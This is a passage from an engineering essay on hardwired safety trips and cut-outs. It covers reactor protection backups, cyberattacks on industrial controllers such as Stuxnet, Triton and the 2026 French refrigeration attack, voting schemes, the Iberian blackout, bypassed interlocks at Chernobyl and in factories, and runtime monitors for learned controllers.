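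The objection to the figure of 1 in a billion is persuasive for the reactor trip, because improving the logic that far cannot make the control rods less likely to jam. It is a weaker argument against the backup. With the revised claims of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, two independent computers would already fail together on only one demand in a million, about as often as Bickel expected the rods to jam. But if one in ten protection-system failures also disabled the other computer, both would fail on about one demand in 92,000. The backup is valuable mainly because nobody could be confident that the two computers were independent.

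Bickel's result also covers only the reactor trip, while the EPR's computers start emergency cooling equipment too. EDF and AREVA studied their own design and found little or no room to relax the original claims, so the American result does not apply directly to the EPR.

### The cost at Hinkley Point C

In January 2024, EDF's company NNB GenCo announced further delays and cost increases at Hinkley Point C. It said adapting the design to British regulations had required 7,000 design changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Media reports increasingly named ONR as the sole cause, although the company had not said so. ONR responded with its October 2024 review.

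ONR could not identify what the 7,000 changes were. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design phase, between 2014 and 2018, and another 2,000 from 2019. About 140 of the 2019 changes (7%) were in the company's most significant category, which includes changes that are important to safety or have a large effect on cost or schedule. Many of the smallest changes were to documents.

These numbers are a poor measure of what the backup cost. EDF and AREVA needed only four change forms for the whole package of control-system improvements, including a safety system built on a platform that did not yet exist. The total number of changes can therefore overstate the cost of British regulation, while the small share of significant changes can understate it.

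The backup added to the cost of the buildings because the extra equipment needed space and cooling. NNB GenCo later redesigned the ventilation, partly because of the control-system changes, and added a floor to two of the buildings that house safety equipment. ONR estimates that the control and ventilation changes to these buildings added less than 2% to the concrete in the main civil works, but it acknowledges that redesigning them took considerable effort. The more reliable ventilation needed its own controller, and NNB GenCo chose a second non-computerised system for it.

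ONR concludes that the changes it reviewed were proportionate, but acknowledges that they took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated. It notes that British law lets a company refuse a safety improvement if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and that the companies never made that argument about the backup or any other change.

This is relevant but not decisive, because a company might accept an expensive change to avoid reopening a settled design, and ONR was judging its own decisions. Its review gives neither the backup's total cost nor an estimate of how much risk the backup removes per pound spent. The evidence that the original design had a serious weakness is much stronger than the evidence that the backup was good value.

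Hardwired logic is also resilient to cyberattack, a benefit ONR names that was not part of the original case for the backup. The backup could stop an accident from escalating even if attackers had compromised the computers. ONR says this alone would now be a compelling reason to have the backup, and that without it the operator would have to spend much more on protecting the software. ONR adds that the backup might save money over the station's life, but gives no figures. The resilience to cyberattack depends on keeping vulnerable computers out of the sensor modules that feed the backup.

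## Safety equipment that cannot be altered over a network

The failure probabilities claimed for the EPR's three systems describe faults that happen by chance. Someone who has broken into a plant's computers can disable the protection system and then make the controller run away, without waiting for both to fail at once. The cyber benefit ONR names at Hinkley Point C is therefore an argument for hardwiring separate from reliability.

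### Chance faults and deliberate ones

Chance faults overheat the water heater's tank about once in 2,000 years. Suppose the owner replaces its thermostat with an equally reliable programmable cut-out on the controller's network, and once in a hundred years an intruder breaks into that network, raises the cut-out's limit and commands heat. Attacks will then overheat the tank about 20 times as often as chance faults do. A cut-out that breaks down ten times less often would not prevent these attacks, because they do not depend on a breakdown. The risk can no longer be calculated by multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and the cut-out, because the same intruder causes both to fail.

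With the original thermostat, the intruder can still command heat but can overheat the tank only if the thermostat has failed. The chance of that at the time of an attack is 1 in 200, so attacks overheat the tank about once in 20,000 years. An intruder who tries every week can improve these odds a little, because the thermostat has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in the year between proof tests and the intruder will probably find out when it does. But each failed attempt trips the heater, which gives the owner a reason to investigate.

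An intruder can also attack many copies of a device at once. Random faults in 700 heaters are spread over years, and if each heater has a thermostat that fails independently, an average of 3.5 will overheat. But one intrusion can overheat all 700 on the same night if their cut-outs accept new settings. Unlike random faults, attacks can be timed to do the most harm. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* attributes a series of attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025 to a single actor and notes that they coincided with low temperatures and snowstorms, though the timing may have been accidental.

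An intruder cannot reprogram a device that has no writable logic, but other attacks remain possible. If the device's sensor contains firmware, someone may be able to falsify its readings. An intruder can also look for a harmful action that the device does not measure.

### Stuxnet

In 2010, computer-security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning a uranium gas at very high speed. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist who analysed the code, describes how the sabotage worked in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013).

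Iran's centrifuges broke down often, so the plant had a protection system that isolated any machine that began to vibrate by closing the valves around it. Digital controllers operated those valves. An early version of Stuxnet took over the controllers and closed valves so that gas could not leave, raising the pressure inside the centrifuges to damage them. Meanwhile, it replayed 21 seconds of normal readings in a loop, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

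A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, it raised the drive frequency from its normal 1,064 Hz to 1,410 Hz and at other times cut it to 2 Hz. The institute estimated that the attack may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. No safety device stopped the attack. Stuxnet was discovered because it had spread to computers outside the plant.

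A hardwired overspeed relay that measured the drive frequency independently could have cut the power well before 1,410 Hz. It would have needed a second limit to detect the slow-downs, and even then it could not have kept the rotors turning. Cutting the power would also have carried a risk, because a rotor that slows down passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly. Against the earlier version of Stuxnet, the useful device would have been a pressure switch with its own sensor, wired directly to valves that release the gas into an empty tank. These devices would have limited what Stuxnet could do in the plant but would not have kept it out.

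### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These were programmable computers, separate from the controllers that ran the plant, and their only function was to shut it down in an emergency. The intruders used a program, which investigators named Triton, to place code in the safety controllers' memory that would let them change the controllers later.

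The plant tripped in June and restarted without anyone discovering the intrusion. It tripped again in August, and investigators found the program. That December, the security company FireEye reported that the controllers had shut the plant down because their redundant processors failed a check comparing their copies of the application code. The intruders had apparently caused the shutdown by mistake. They had not yet used their access to disable a trip or cause an accident, so nobody knows for certain what they planned to do next. In 2020 the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute that it linked to the program.

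The safety controllers did put the plant into its safe state, through a self-check meant to detect broken components. But the check worked because the attackers made a mistake, and more careful attackers might have kept the copies consistent.

Relay logic could not have accepted the intruders' code. If they had disabled the safety controllers and then created a dangerous pressure, a hardwired trip on that pressure would still have worked. The trip would not have prevented the break-in or the two shutdowns. A realistic lesson is to hardwire the few trips that guard against explosions and toxic releases. The case does not show that the plant should have replaced all its safety logic with relays, because relay logic is no longer simple when there are hundreds of trip inputs.

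### False readings and ruined compressors in 2026

Attacks on physical equipment have since become more common, and many targets are much less well defended than a petrochemical plant. In April 2026, US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers had broken into programmable controllers in several sectors, including water. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* dates the activity to March or earlier and describes operators seeing numbers the attackers had chosen. The attacks caused disruption and financial losses, but the warning did not document a catastrophic physical failure, as Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* (2026) points out.

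Hackers attacked water plants again in the summer. The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges* lists hacks of US treatment plants in July. TechRadar's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir piraté les congélateurs de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reports a coordinated attack in August on more than 30 water services in Minnesota.

False displays are a serious problem for any plant that relies on its operators as a safeguard. An operator who sees only the screen will not know to respond to an overfilled tank if the screen shows it half full. A float switch wired to the pump's contactor stops the pump whatever the screen shows, and a mechanical gauge on the tank lets the operator check the screen's reading.

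An intruder at an Israeli food producer caused expensive damage by switching valves in a refrigeration system to manual and holding them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, which are built to compress gas, and ruined them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system around replacements that did not match the originals. Help Net Security takes the case from a survey by the security company Kaspersky of about forty incidents in the second quarter of 2026, few of which reached any machinery. According to its analysis, those few differed from the rest in the intruders' knowledge of the process. In the same quarter, researchers examined a program that was aimed at Israeli water and desalination plants but deleted itself because of a programming error.

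Refrigeration compressors usually have a high-pressure cut-out, but liquid can reach the inlet without the outlet pressure exceeding the cut-out's limit. A float switch in the vessel ahead of the compressor would protect against this more directly if it were wired to cut the motor's power when liquid rises too high. The published account does not mention one.

### The French refrigeration attack

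On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French sites, most of them supermarkets. They misused the defrost function, which normally warms the cooling coils briefly to melt frost. According to the official findings summarised in Diario TI's *Francia culpa a Irán del sabotaje a la refrigeración de 700 supermercados*, the intruders started defrost cycles with no time limit, raised the defrost temperatures and disabled the temperature probes' alerts. One supermarket group said its cabinets heated up for six hours. The government counted at least 15 fires and the Paris prosecutor about 20. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran rejects the accusation.

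It is unclear whether the equipment had thermal cut-outs separate from the controllers. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) covers the altered settings, the fires and the evidence against Iran, but not cut-outs. The fires suggest that some units had none, or had cut-outs that failed, were in the wrong place or were set too high. Most sites reported no fire, perhaps because their cut-outs worked or their heaters were too weak to ignite anything. Inspecting the burnt units and a sample of the others would answer the question, and the results would be more useful to refrigeration engineers than further detail about the intruders.

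Several stores did report other safeguards:

- At a store in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the cold room reached 50 °C and set off the sprinklers, according to its manager, whom ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes. In an ordinary automatic sprinkler, heat opens the head without any software. The water flooded the stockroom, but a sprinkler does not turn off a heater.
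- At a store in Mirepoix, in the south-west, an alarm called the managers at 2 a.m. and the refrigeration engineer arrived at 6 a.m., as Inside Retail's *What France's fridge hack means for Australian supermarkets* recounts. A trip would not have needed the engineer.

A bimetal thermostat on the cooling coil, wired in series with the defrost heater, would be a simple cut-out for this hazard. Frost melts at 0 °C, so the contact could open at 15 °C and still allow a complete defrost. No controller setting could then heat the cabinet to 50 °C. The thermostat would greatly reduce the risk of fire, but it would not protect the food if an intruder switched off the cooling. For that, a store needs a separate probe and alarm, as a security engineer recommends in Clubic's *« Ça ne demande pas de technicité supplémentaire »*, and someone close enough to respond. When a later attack raised the temperature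 in cold rooms used by the French blood service, staff noticed quickly and moved some of the blood to other units.

AI is also making attackers faster. Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that AI can find and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while companies running critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from an incident.

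### Engineering out the worst consequences

In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued that the features that make digital systems useful, such as easy communication and easy modification, also make them vulnerable, so better security software will never fully solve the problem. For the most critical systems, he recommended keeping people in the decision loop, using analogue devices as a check on digital ones, and giving up functions that are merely convenient, because each extra function can give an attacker another way in.

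A cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and crews restored it within hours by going to substations and closing breakers by hand. US Senators Angus King and Jim Risch took this as evidence for keeping some manual and analogue equipment, and Congress passed their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2019 as part of a defence bill. The act set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories would work with volunteer companies to find vulnerabilities and evaluate defences. These defences included analogue, purpose-built and physical controls, but the act did not require any utility to install them.

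Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, had meanwhile developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. This method starts by assuming that a capable attacker will get in, and has four steps:

1. The owner picks the few events that the organisation could not tolerate, such as the loss of a transformer that takes years to replace.
2. Engineers map everything those events depend on, including suppliers, maintenance laptops and documents.
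3. The team works out, from the attacker's side, how someone could bring each event about.
4. Engineers change the plant to make the event impossible or much less harmful, if they can, and otherwise improve detection and recovery.

Cyber-informed engineering is the broader practice of asking such questions while a system is still being designed. The Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022. The reasoning is sound, but the benefit is hard to measure because an attack that a relief valve limits to a minor nuisance may never appear in incident statistics.

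*Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019), by Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone, describes a cheaper procedure for existing plants. Process plants already keep hazard studies that list the causes and safeguards for each possible accident. The reviewer checks whether an attacker could use the control system to produce each cause or disable each safeguard. If an attacker could produce a cause and disable all of its safeguards, the plant needs either a safeguard that can't be hacked or much stronger network security around the existing ones. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate how often attacks will happen, which nobody has good data on.

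### A pump with two kinds of protection

Some pumps push a fixed volume of liquid into a pipe on every turn. If a valve downstream closes, the pressure rises until the pump stops or something breaks. If the pipe is safe up to 16 bar, a software limit could be set to stop the pump at 12 bar, and a spring-loaded relief valve could be set to open at 14 bar and return the liquid to the supply tank.

Suppose the downstream valve closes by accident once every 10 years, each safeguard fails on 1 demand in 100, and an intruder takes over the control system once every 50 years. The intruder closes the valve and raises every software limit.

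| Protection | Overpressure from chance faults | Overpressure from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One software limit | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 50 years |
| Two software limits on one network | Once in 100,000 years, if independent | Once in 50 years |
| Relief valve only | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| Software limit and relief valve | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |

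A second software limit protects against chance faults as well as a relief valve does. It adds no protection against attacks, whereas the relief valve makes an accident from an attack a hundred times rarer. The intrusion rate is a guess, but changing it doesn't affect this ratio. If break-ins happened once in 500 years instead, every figure in the last column would be ten times larger.

The hazard review gives the same answer without using any numbers. An intruder can close the downstream valve, change the software limit and suppress the alarm on the operator's screen, but can't hold a relief valve closed over a network. The pipe therefore passes the review only with the relief valve in place.

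The designer must choose the relief valve with an attacker in mind. Suppose the valve can pass 20 cubic metres an hour, the pump's flow at its normal drive frequency of 50 Hz. If the drive accepts a command for 60 Hz, the pump will deliver 24 cubic metres an hour, and the pressure may keep rising even with the relief valve fully open. The valve must therefore be sized for the highest speed the hardware allows, not the highest the software normally requests. Any isolating valve beneath it must be manual and locked open. The relief valve protects only the pipe, so an intruder could still close the supply and run the pump dry. If losing the pump would be unacceptable, the owner also needs a relay that cuts the motor's power when its load drops too low.

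### What remains, and what it costs

Hardwired safeguards force an attacker to visit each site, so one person can't attack hundreds of sites in one night. Someone at the machine can still alter them, and insiders know which safeguards matter, but some insiders work remotely. *Man jailed for supermarket refrigeration hack*, from Cooling Post, describes a former employee of a Dutch refrigeration contractor who used existing passwords to change a supermarket's temperatures. A fixed thermostat would limit the harm that either such a person or a foreign intelligence service could do.

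Owners also have good reasons to connect equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains that European food rules require timestamped temperature records and an alarm for abnormal rises, and that remote access lets engineers diagnose faults without a visit. A bimetal thermostat cannot signal that its contacts are wearing out, so its owner has to pay for regular tests. Keeping the controller connected and making only the cut-out non-programmable resolves most of this conflict between connectivity and safety. A spare contact on the cut-out's relay can signal a trip to the controller without letting the controller prevent one.

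Spare parts and skills are a harder problem, as analogue products disappear and fewer technicians know how to test relays. Software ages too, and unlike a relay, it can become easier to attack remotely as it gets older. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss said that the hacked French controllers were legacy models that no longer received security updates.

The strongest argument against adding hardwired devices everywhere is that cheaper measures prevent many attacks. After the French attack, British researchers found a similar weakness in a popular local make of controller. Tom's Hardware's *Thousands of vulnerable fridges patched against cyberattacks in secret operation* reports that supermarkets and other owners disconnected thousands of controllers from the internet, sometimes by unplugging the network cable. This was much faster than fitting thermostats to tens of thousands of fridges. A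 one-way link, whose hardware can only send data out, would let a store keep its temperature records without accepting commands.

These measures restrict access, but people tend to restore it by plugging the cable back in for a repair or connecting an infected laptop behind the one-way link. Natanz had no direct internet connection, but Stuxnet could travel on USB drives. The Saudi safety controllers had a physical key switch that was supposed to prevent reprogramming, but the plant had left it in the programming position. Investigators also found that the intruders' code, once installed, could accept further changes whatever the key's position, because the switch relied on software to block them. A key that physically breaks the write circuit would be much safer.

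Disconnection and one-way links are probably a better use of money for most equipment, where the worst outcome is spoiled stock or a day's lost production. A heater that can start a fire or a pump that can burst a pipe should also have a fixed cut-out or relief valve, which still works if someone makes a mistake with the network.

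## When tripping is not safe: lost functions, false trips and bypassed interlocks

The relief valve on the pump is a good safeguard partly because sending liquid back to its tank harms nobody. Every cut-out depends on the machine having a safe state that a simple action, such as opening a contact, can reach. If the machine has no such state, a cut-out can cause harm even when it works as designed. Each guidance unit on the Ariane 5, for example, shut itself down safely when it met an error, and the rocket was lost as a result.

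Whether it is safe to turn a machine off depends on what the machine is for. Turning off a water heater leaves someone with a cold bath, but turning off the same heater in an incubator for premature babies would become dangerous after a while.

| Machine | What a trip does | What remains to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Water heater | Cuts the heating current | Cold water |
| Radiotherapy beam | Stops the radiation | A treatment to finish later |
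| Reactor | Stops the chain reaction | Heat from radioactive decay |
| Aircraft engine | Cuts the fuel | An aircraft that still has to land |
| Ventilator | Stops the air supply | A patient who cannot breathe unaided |
| Power grid | Disconnects generators or customers | Customers without power, and a disturbed grid |

The premise that tripping is safe holds for the heater and the beam, and partly for the reactor. Just after a shutdown, decay in the fuel still produces about 7% of the heat of full-power operation. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 210 megawatts, enough to boil away about 90 kilograms of water a second. Pumps therefore have to keep running after the rods drop, and they need electricity.

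The premise fails for the last three machines because they have no safe state, and a cut-out cannot provide one, whether engineers programmed the controller or trained it on data. Designers must instead keep the function going with a second engine, a battery, or a hand-operated bag for the ventilator patient. A cut-out can still guard against a single hazard inside such a machine. For example, a relief valve on a ventilator limits the pressure in the patient's lungs while air continues to flow.

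### Missed trips and false trips

Even where a safe state exists, a false trip has a downside, and designers can usually reduce false trips only by accepting more missed trips or paying for more equipment. Voting between channels illustrates this trade-off. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to act on a demand, like the water heater's thermostat just before its yearly proof test. Suppose also that each channel gives a false trip signal once in ten years, and that a technician takes a day to repair the channel.

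With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the machine, so a trip is missed only if both channels fail. If each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing, independently of the other, the probability that both fail is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. But a false signal from either channel also stops the machine.

With two-out-of-two voting, both channels must agree to trip, so one dead channel blocks the trip. The probability of a missed trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 1 in 50. A false trip now requires a false signal from the second channel during the day the first is awaiting repair.

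For two-out-of-three voting, the formula used earlier for the heater's three channels gives about 3 × 0.01², or 3 in 10,000.

| Vote | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 in 100 demands | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 demands | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of two | 1 in 50 demands | Once in 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | 3 in 10,000 demands | Once in 6,000 years |

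These figures assume independent channels. If 5% of false signals come from a shared cause, such as a lightning strike, both two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting cause a false trip about once in 200 years. That is still forty times less often than with one-out-of-two voting.

The best voting scheme depends on how much harm a false trip does compared with a missed one. With one demand every ten years, one-out-of-two voting prevents about one more accident every 50,000 years than two-out-of-three, but causes one more false trip every five years. It is therefore the better choice only if an accident does more than about 10,000 times as much harm as a false trip. For a heater whose false trips each cost a £100 call-out, the accident would have to cost over £1 million. Two-out-of-two beats two-out-of-three only if a false trip does about 18 times as much harm as a missed trip, which is possible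 for a device that shuts down an aircraft engine.

This comparison treats a false trip as a fixed cost. On a power grid, one trip can also cause the next.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that 55 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says this was the first European blackout driven by excessive voltage. Much of the collapse consisted of power plants disconnecting to protect themselves.

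The mechanism involves reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the magnetic and electric fields of connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment with coils absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, which raises the voltage. Spain's renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their useful output, so a plant that reduced its output also absorbed less reactive power, regardless of the voltage.

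In the half hour before the collapse, operators had damped two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded and so pushed the voltage up, although it stayed within its limits. Then generation began to disappear:

| Time | What reduced its output or disconnected | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants, mostly by reducing output | 500 MW |
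| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Wind, solar and solar-thermal plants behind one transformer near Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar and solar-thermal plants at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

The voltage in southern Spain then rose sharply, and many more generators tripped. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid, and by 12:33:24 they had lost their last link to France.

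The Granada transformer tripped with its high-voltage side at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's upper grid limit of 435 kV, according to the panel's figure cited in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). In such cases, the relay that trips the transformer often measures voltage on the low-voltage side, and the transformer's ratio changes only in slow mechanical steps. At the nominal ratio of 400 to 220, 417.9 kV becomes 230 kV. If the transformer were still set for a lower grid voltage, at a ratio of 1.7 to 1 for example, it would become 246 kV, just above the lower-voltage network's 245 kV limit.

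The Badajoz trips are harder to judge. A recording for one of them shows 435.4 kV, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports the panel's caution that the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. The panel could not explain most of the trips in the last group. Several owners told it they had no fault records (pv magazine, *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout*, 2026), so nobody can list all the plants that tripped too early.

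According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found that some plants had thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kV but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even a plant that followed the rules could have little or no margin.

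Each trip then made the next more likely. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and this absorption stopped when they tripped. Albustami and Taha describe the effect with a ratio, which divides the voltage rise that an event causes at a relay by the relay's remaining margin. If one trip raises the voltage at a neighbouring plant by 3 kV, and that plant's relay is 2 kV below its threshold, the ratio is 1.5, so the neighbour trips too and removes its own absorption. If the relay has a delay, only a rise that lasts for the whole delay counts.

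The relays were independent in that no controller fault stopped them from acting, and each protected its own plant's equipment. But a disconnected plant is a lost function for the grid. Adding more relays of the same kind or lowering their thresholds would have started the cascade sooner.

The grid's automatic defence disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which is normally a sign of too little generation. It did not help here because the problem was high voltage. The customers' equipment was absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking this defence would not have prevented the blackout either.

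Premature trips were one cause among several. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Better thresholds alone might have gained operators only a few seconds, not enough to reconnect the shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power), which Spain switches by hand. In Portugal, where all but the smallest renewable plants help control the voltage, no generator tripped until 12:33:18.

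Removing overvoltage protection would be a poor response, since high voltage can destroy equipment. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the European panel wants grid operators to check the thresholds and minimum delays of local protection. The panel also wants plants to withstand short overvoltages better. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already called for a review of these settings. It had an interest in blaming the plants, and Spain's competition regulator has since opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the power companies. The panel nevertheless agreed with Red Eléctrica about the settings.

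Checking each relay separately is not enough, because its margin depends on what neighbouring relays do. Albustami and Taha's method calculates which relays an event would trip. On a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' reaction time. It needs data on relay settings and local voltages that grid operators often lack. If the data are too poor, it reports that it cannot establish that the plant is safe.

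Most of the relays involved are digital, and the inverters that connect solar and wind plants to the grid are programmable. A hardwired relay with the same threshold and no delay would have disconnected its plant at the same moment. The blackout therefore provides evidence about local trip logic but little about hardwiring. Programmable equipment may be easier to repair, because its owner can correct a threshold in many inverters remotely, although the same access would be useful to an attacker.

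### The protections disabled at Chernobyl

Operators can also disable trips that they expect to get in their way. Before the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they switched off several protections for a test of the reactor's cooling, which must continue even after a trip. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* explains that the engineers wanted to know whether, after a loss of station power, the slowing turbine could run the main cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over.

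A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International lists two of the disabled trips. At 00:36 the operators had trouble controlling the water level in the steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from water, and disabled one of the trips on that level. Another trip, suited to low power, still gave adequate protection. At 00:43 they disabled the trip that would have shut down the reactor when both turbine generators stopped, so they could repeat the test if necessary. This probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds, though early accounts treated it as the fatal mistake.

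An intact trip would have driven in the same control rods that the operators drove in by hand at the end of the test. Nearly all of those rods were far out of the core. Each had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing part, so when a fully raised rod moved down, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the chain reaction sped up there before the absorbing part of the rods arrived, and an explosion destroyed the reactor within seconds.

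IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) revised the agency's 1986 account using new information. It withdrew or played down most of the accusations that the staff had broken rules, and accepted that disabling the protections had not been an original cause of the accident. It still held that the reactor's power had begun to rise before the shutdown because the pumps were slowing. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed this in *Nuclear Engineering International*. He argued that the automatic regulator had kept the power from rising, which would mean that the shutdown started the surge.

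At Chernobyl, a missing interlock probably mattered more than the disabled ones. The rules required operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core, but no automatic trip enforced this. The Soviet delegation told experts in 1986 that the designers had considered operators less likely to fail than an automatic system. An automatic trip would have had to act early, while enough rods were still in the core for a shutdown to work. Designers therefore need to check that a trip is safe from every state the machine can reach, including states the rules forbid.

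### How often people defeat machine guards

The operators at Chernobyl disabled trips for one unusual test, but people in factories routinely disable interlocks. A common interlock is a switch that stops a machine tool when someone opens its guard. Workers defeat it by bridging the contacts or fixing a spare actuator to the switch.

German accident insurers commissioned the best-known study of bypassing protective devices. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) report estimates from safety experts in metalworking, who returned 940 questionnaires. On average, the experts thought that workers had defeated 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily, and that this caused a quarter of accidents on the machines. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) notes that bypassing was also widespread on newer machines.

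*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey by DGUV (the umbrella body of the German insurers), collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%.

The fall from 37% to 27% does not show that bypassing has declined, because the earlier study counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in all industries. In wood and metal processing alone, the later estimate was 39.6%. Both figures are also based on opinion, and DGUV recruited its respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media instead of drawing a random sample. *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland* cites a British analysis of 100 accident reports that attributed about 12% of the accidents to bypassing.

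Studies agree more on why workers defeat safeguards than on how often they do it. In the DGUV survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often defeat safeguards, and just over half named setting up and repair. Workers need to see the machine move to do these jobs. Movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were the most common target. 45% of respondents said that workers defeated them frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which obstruct the work less. Research for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, summarised in *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, also found that poor machine design was a major factor.

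Half of the DGUV respondents had seen a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been bypassed, and a fifth had seen the manufacturer's own staff bypass one. Where superiors tolerated the practice, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 18% elsewhere. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because a company with badly designed machines may have both more accidents and more tolerant managers.

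### Reducing the need for a bypass

Reducing false trips improves safety as well as convenience, because operators may bypass an interlock that trips too often. One-out-of-two voting misses only 1 in 10,000 required trips, but if false trips annoy operators so much that they disable it 1% of the time, it misses about 1 in 100. Two-out-of-three voting, which gives them little reason to interfere, then misses about one-thirtieth as many.

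Workers usually bypass a machine guard because a correct trip stops work they need to do, so the designer has to provide a safe way to do that work. *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* suggests viewing panels, and a mode in which the machine runs with restricted performance while the guard is open. For example, the motor could turn slowly, and only while the worker holds down a button. The article also recommends coded switches, which a worker cannot defeat with a spare actuator. These switches make a bypass harder but don't remove the reason for it, so they work best after the designer has dealt with that reason.

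Some bypasses are unavoidable, for instance when a technician tests a sensor, so their duration matters. The water heater's cut-out has a pfd of 0.005. Bypassing it for an hour a week adds 0.006, which roughly doubles the risk. If someone forgets to remove the bypass for one month in the year, the pfd rises to about 0.09, nearly eighteen times the original. A timer relay that restores the cut-out after an hour prevents this without relying on memory. The true risk during that hour may be higher than these averages indicate, because faults are more likely while people are working on the equipment.

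A key limits who can start a bypass, but the Saudi plant whose safety controllers Triton attacked had left its key switch in the programming position. A lock that releases the key only in the normal position is better, especially if the same key opens something staff need every day. Some machines use one key for both the guard and the power supply, so nobody can open the guard without first removing the key from the power switch.

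A log of every override, with its time and reason, lets managers see which interlocks get in the way and which bypasses are still in force. If workers override a guard every morning, redesigning it is more useful than posting another warning notice.

In a voted system, the effect of a bypass also depends on how it is wired. If a technician disables one of three channels and the circuit counts it as a vote against tripping, both remaining channels must act, and the chance of a missed trip rises from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. If the circuit counts the disabled channel as a vote to trip, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but a single false signal will then stop the machine.

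## Fixed safety limits around learned controllers

The trips described so far compare a measurement with a limit, regardless of how the controller produced its commands. Engineers can therefore put the same kind of limit around a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error instead of written rules. Many learned controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The result is usually a neural network with hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail.

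Cutting the power is not always a good response, because a robot balancing a pole will drop it. Engineers therefore also use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the system exceeds a safety limit.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It combines a high-performance controller, a trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two drives the machine. The high-performance controller can be as complex as its designers like, and nobody has to verify it. The trusted controller performs worse but is simple enough to analyse.

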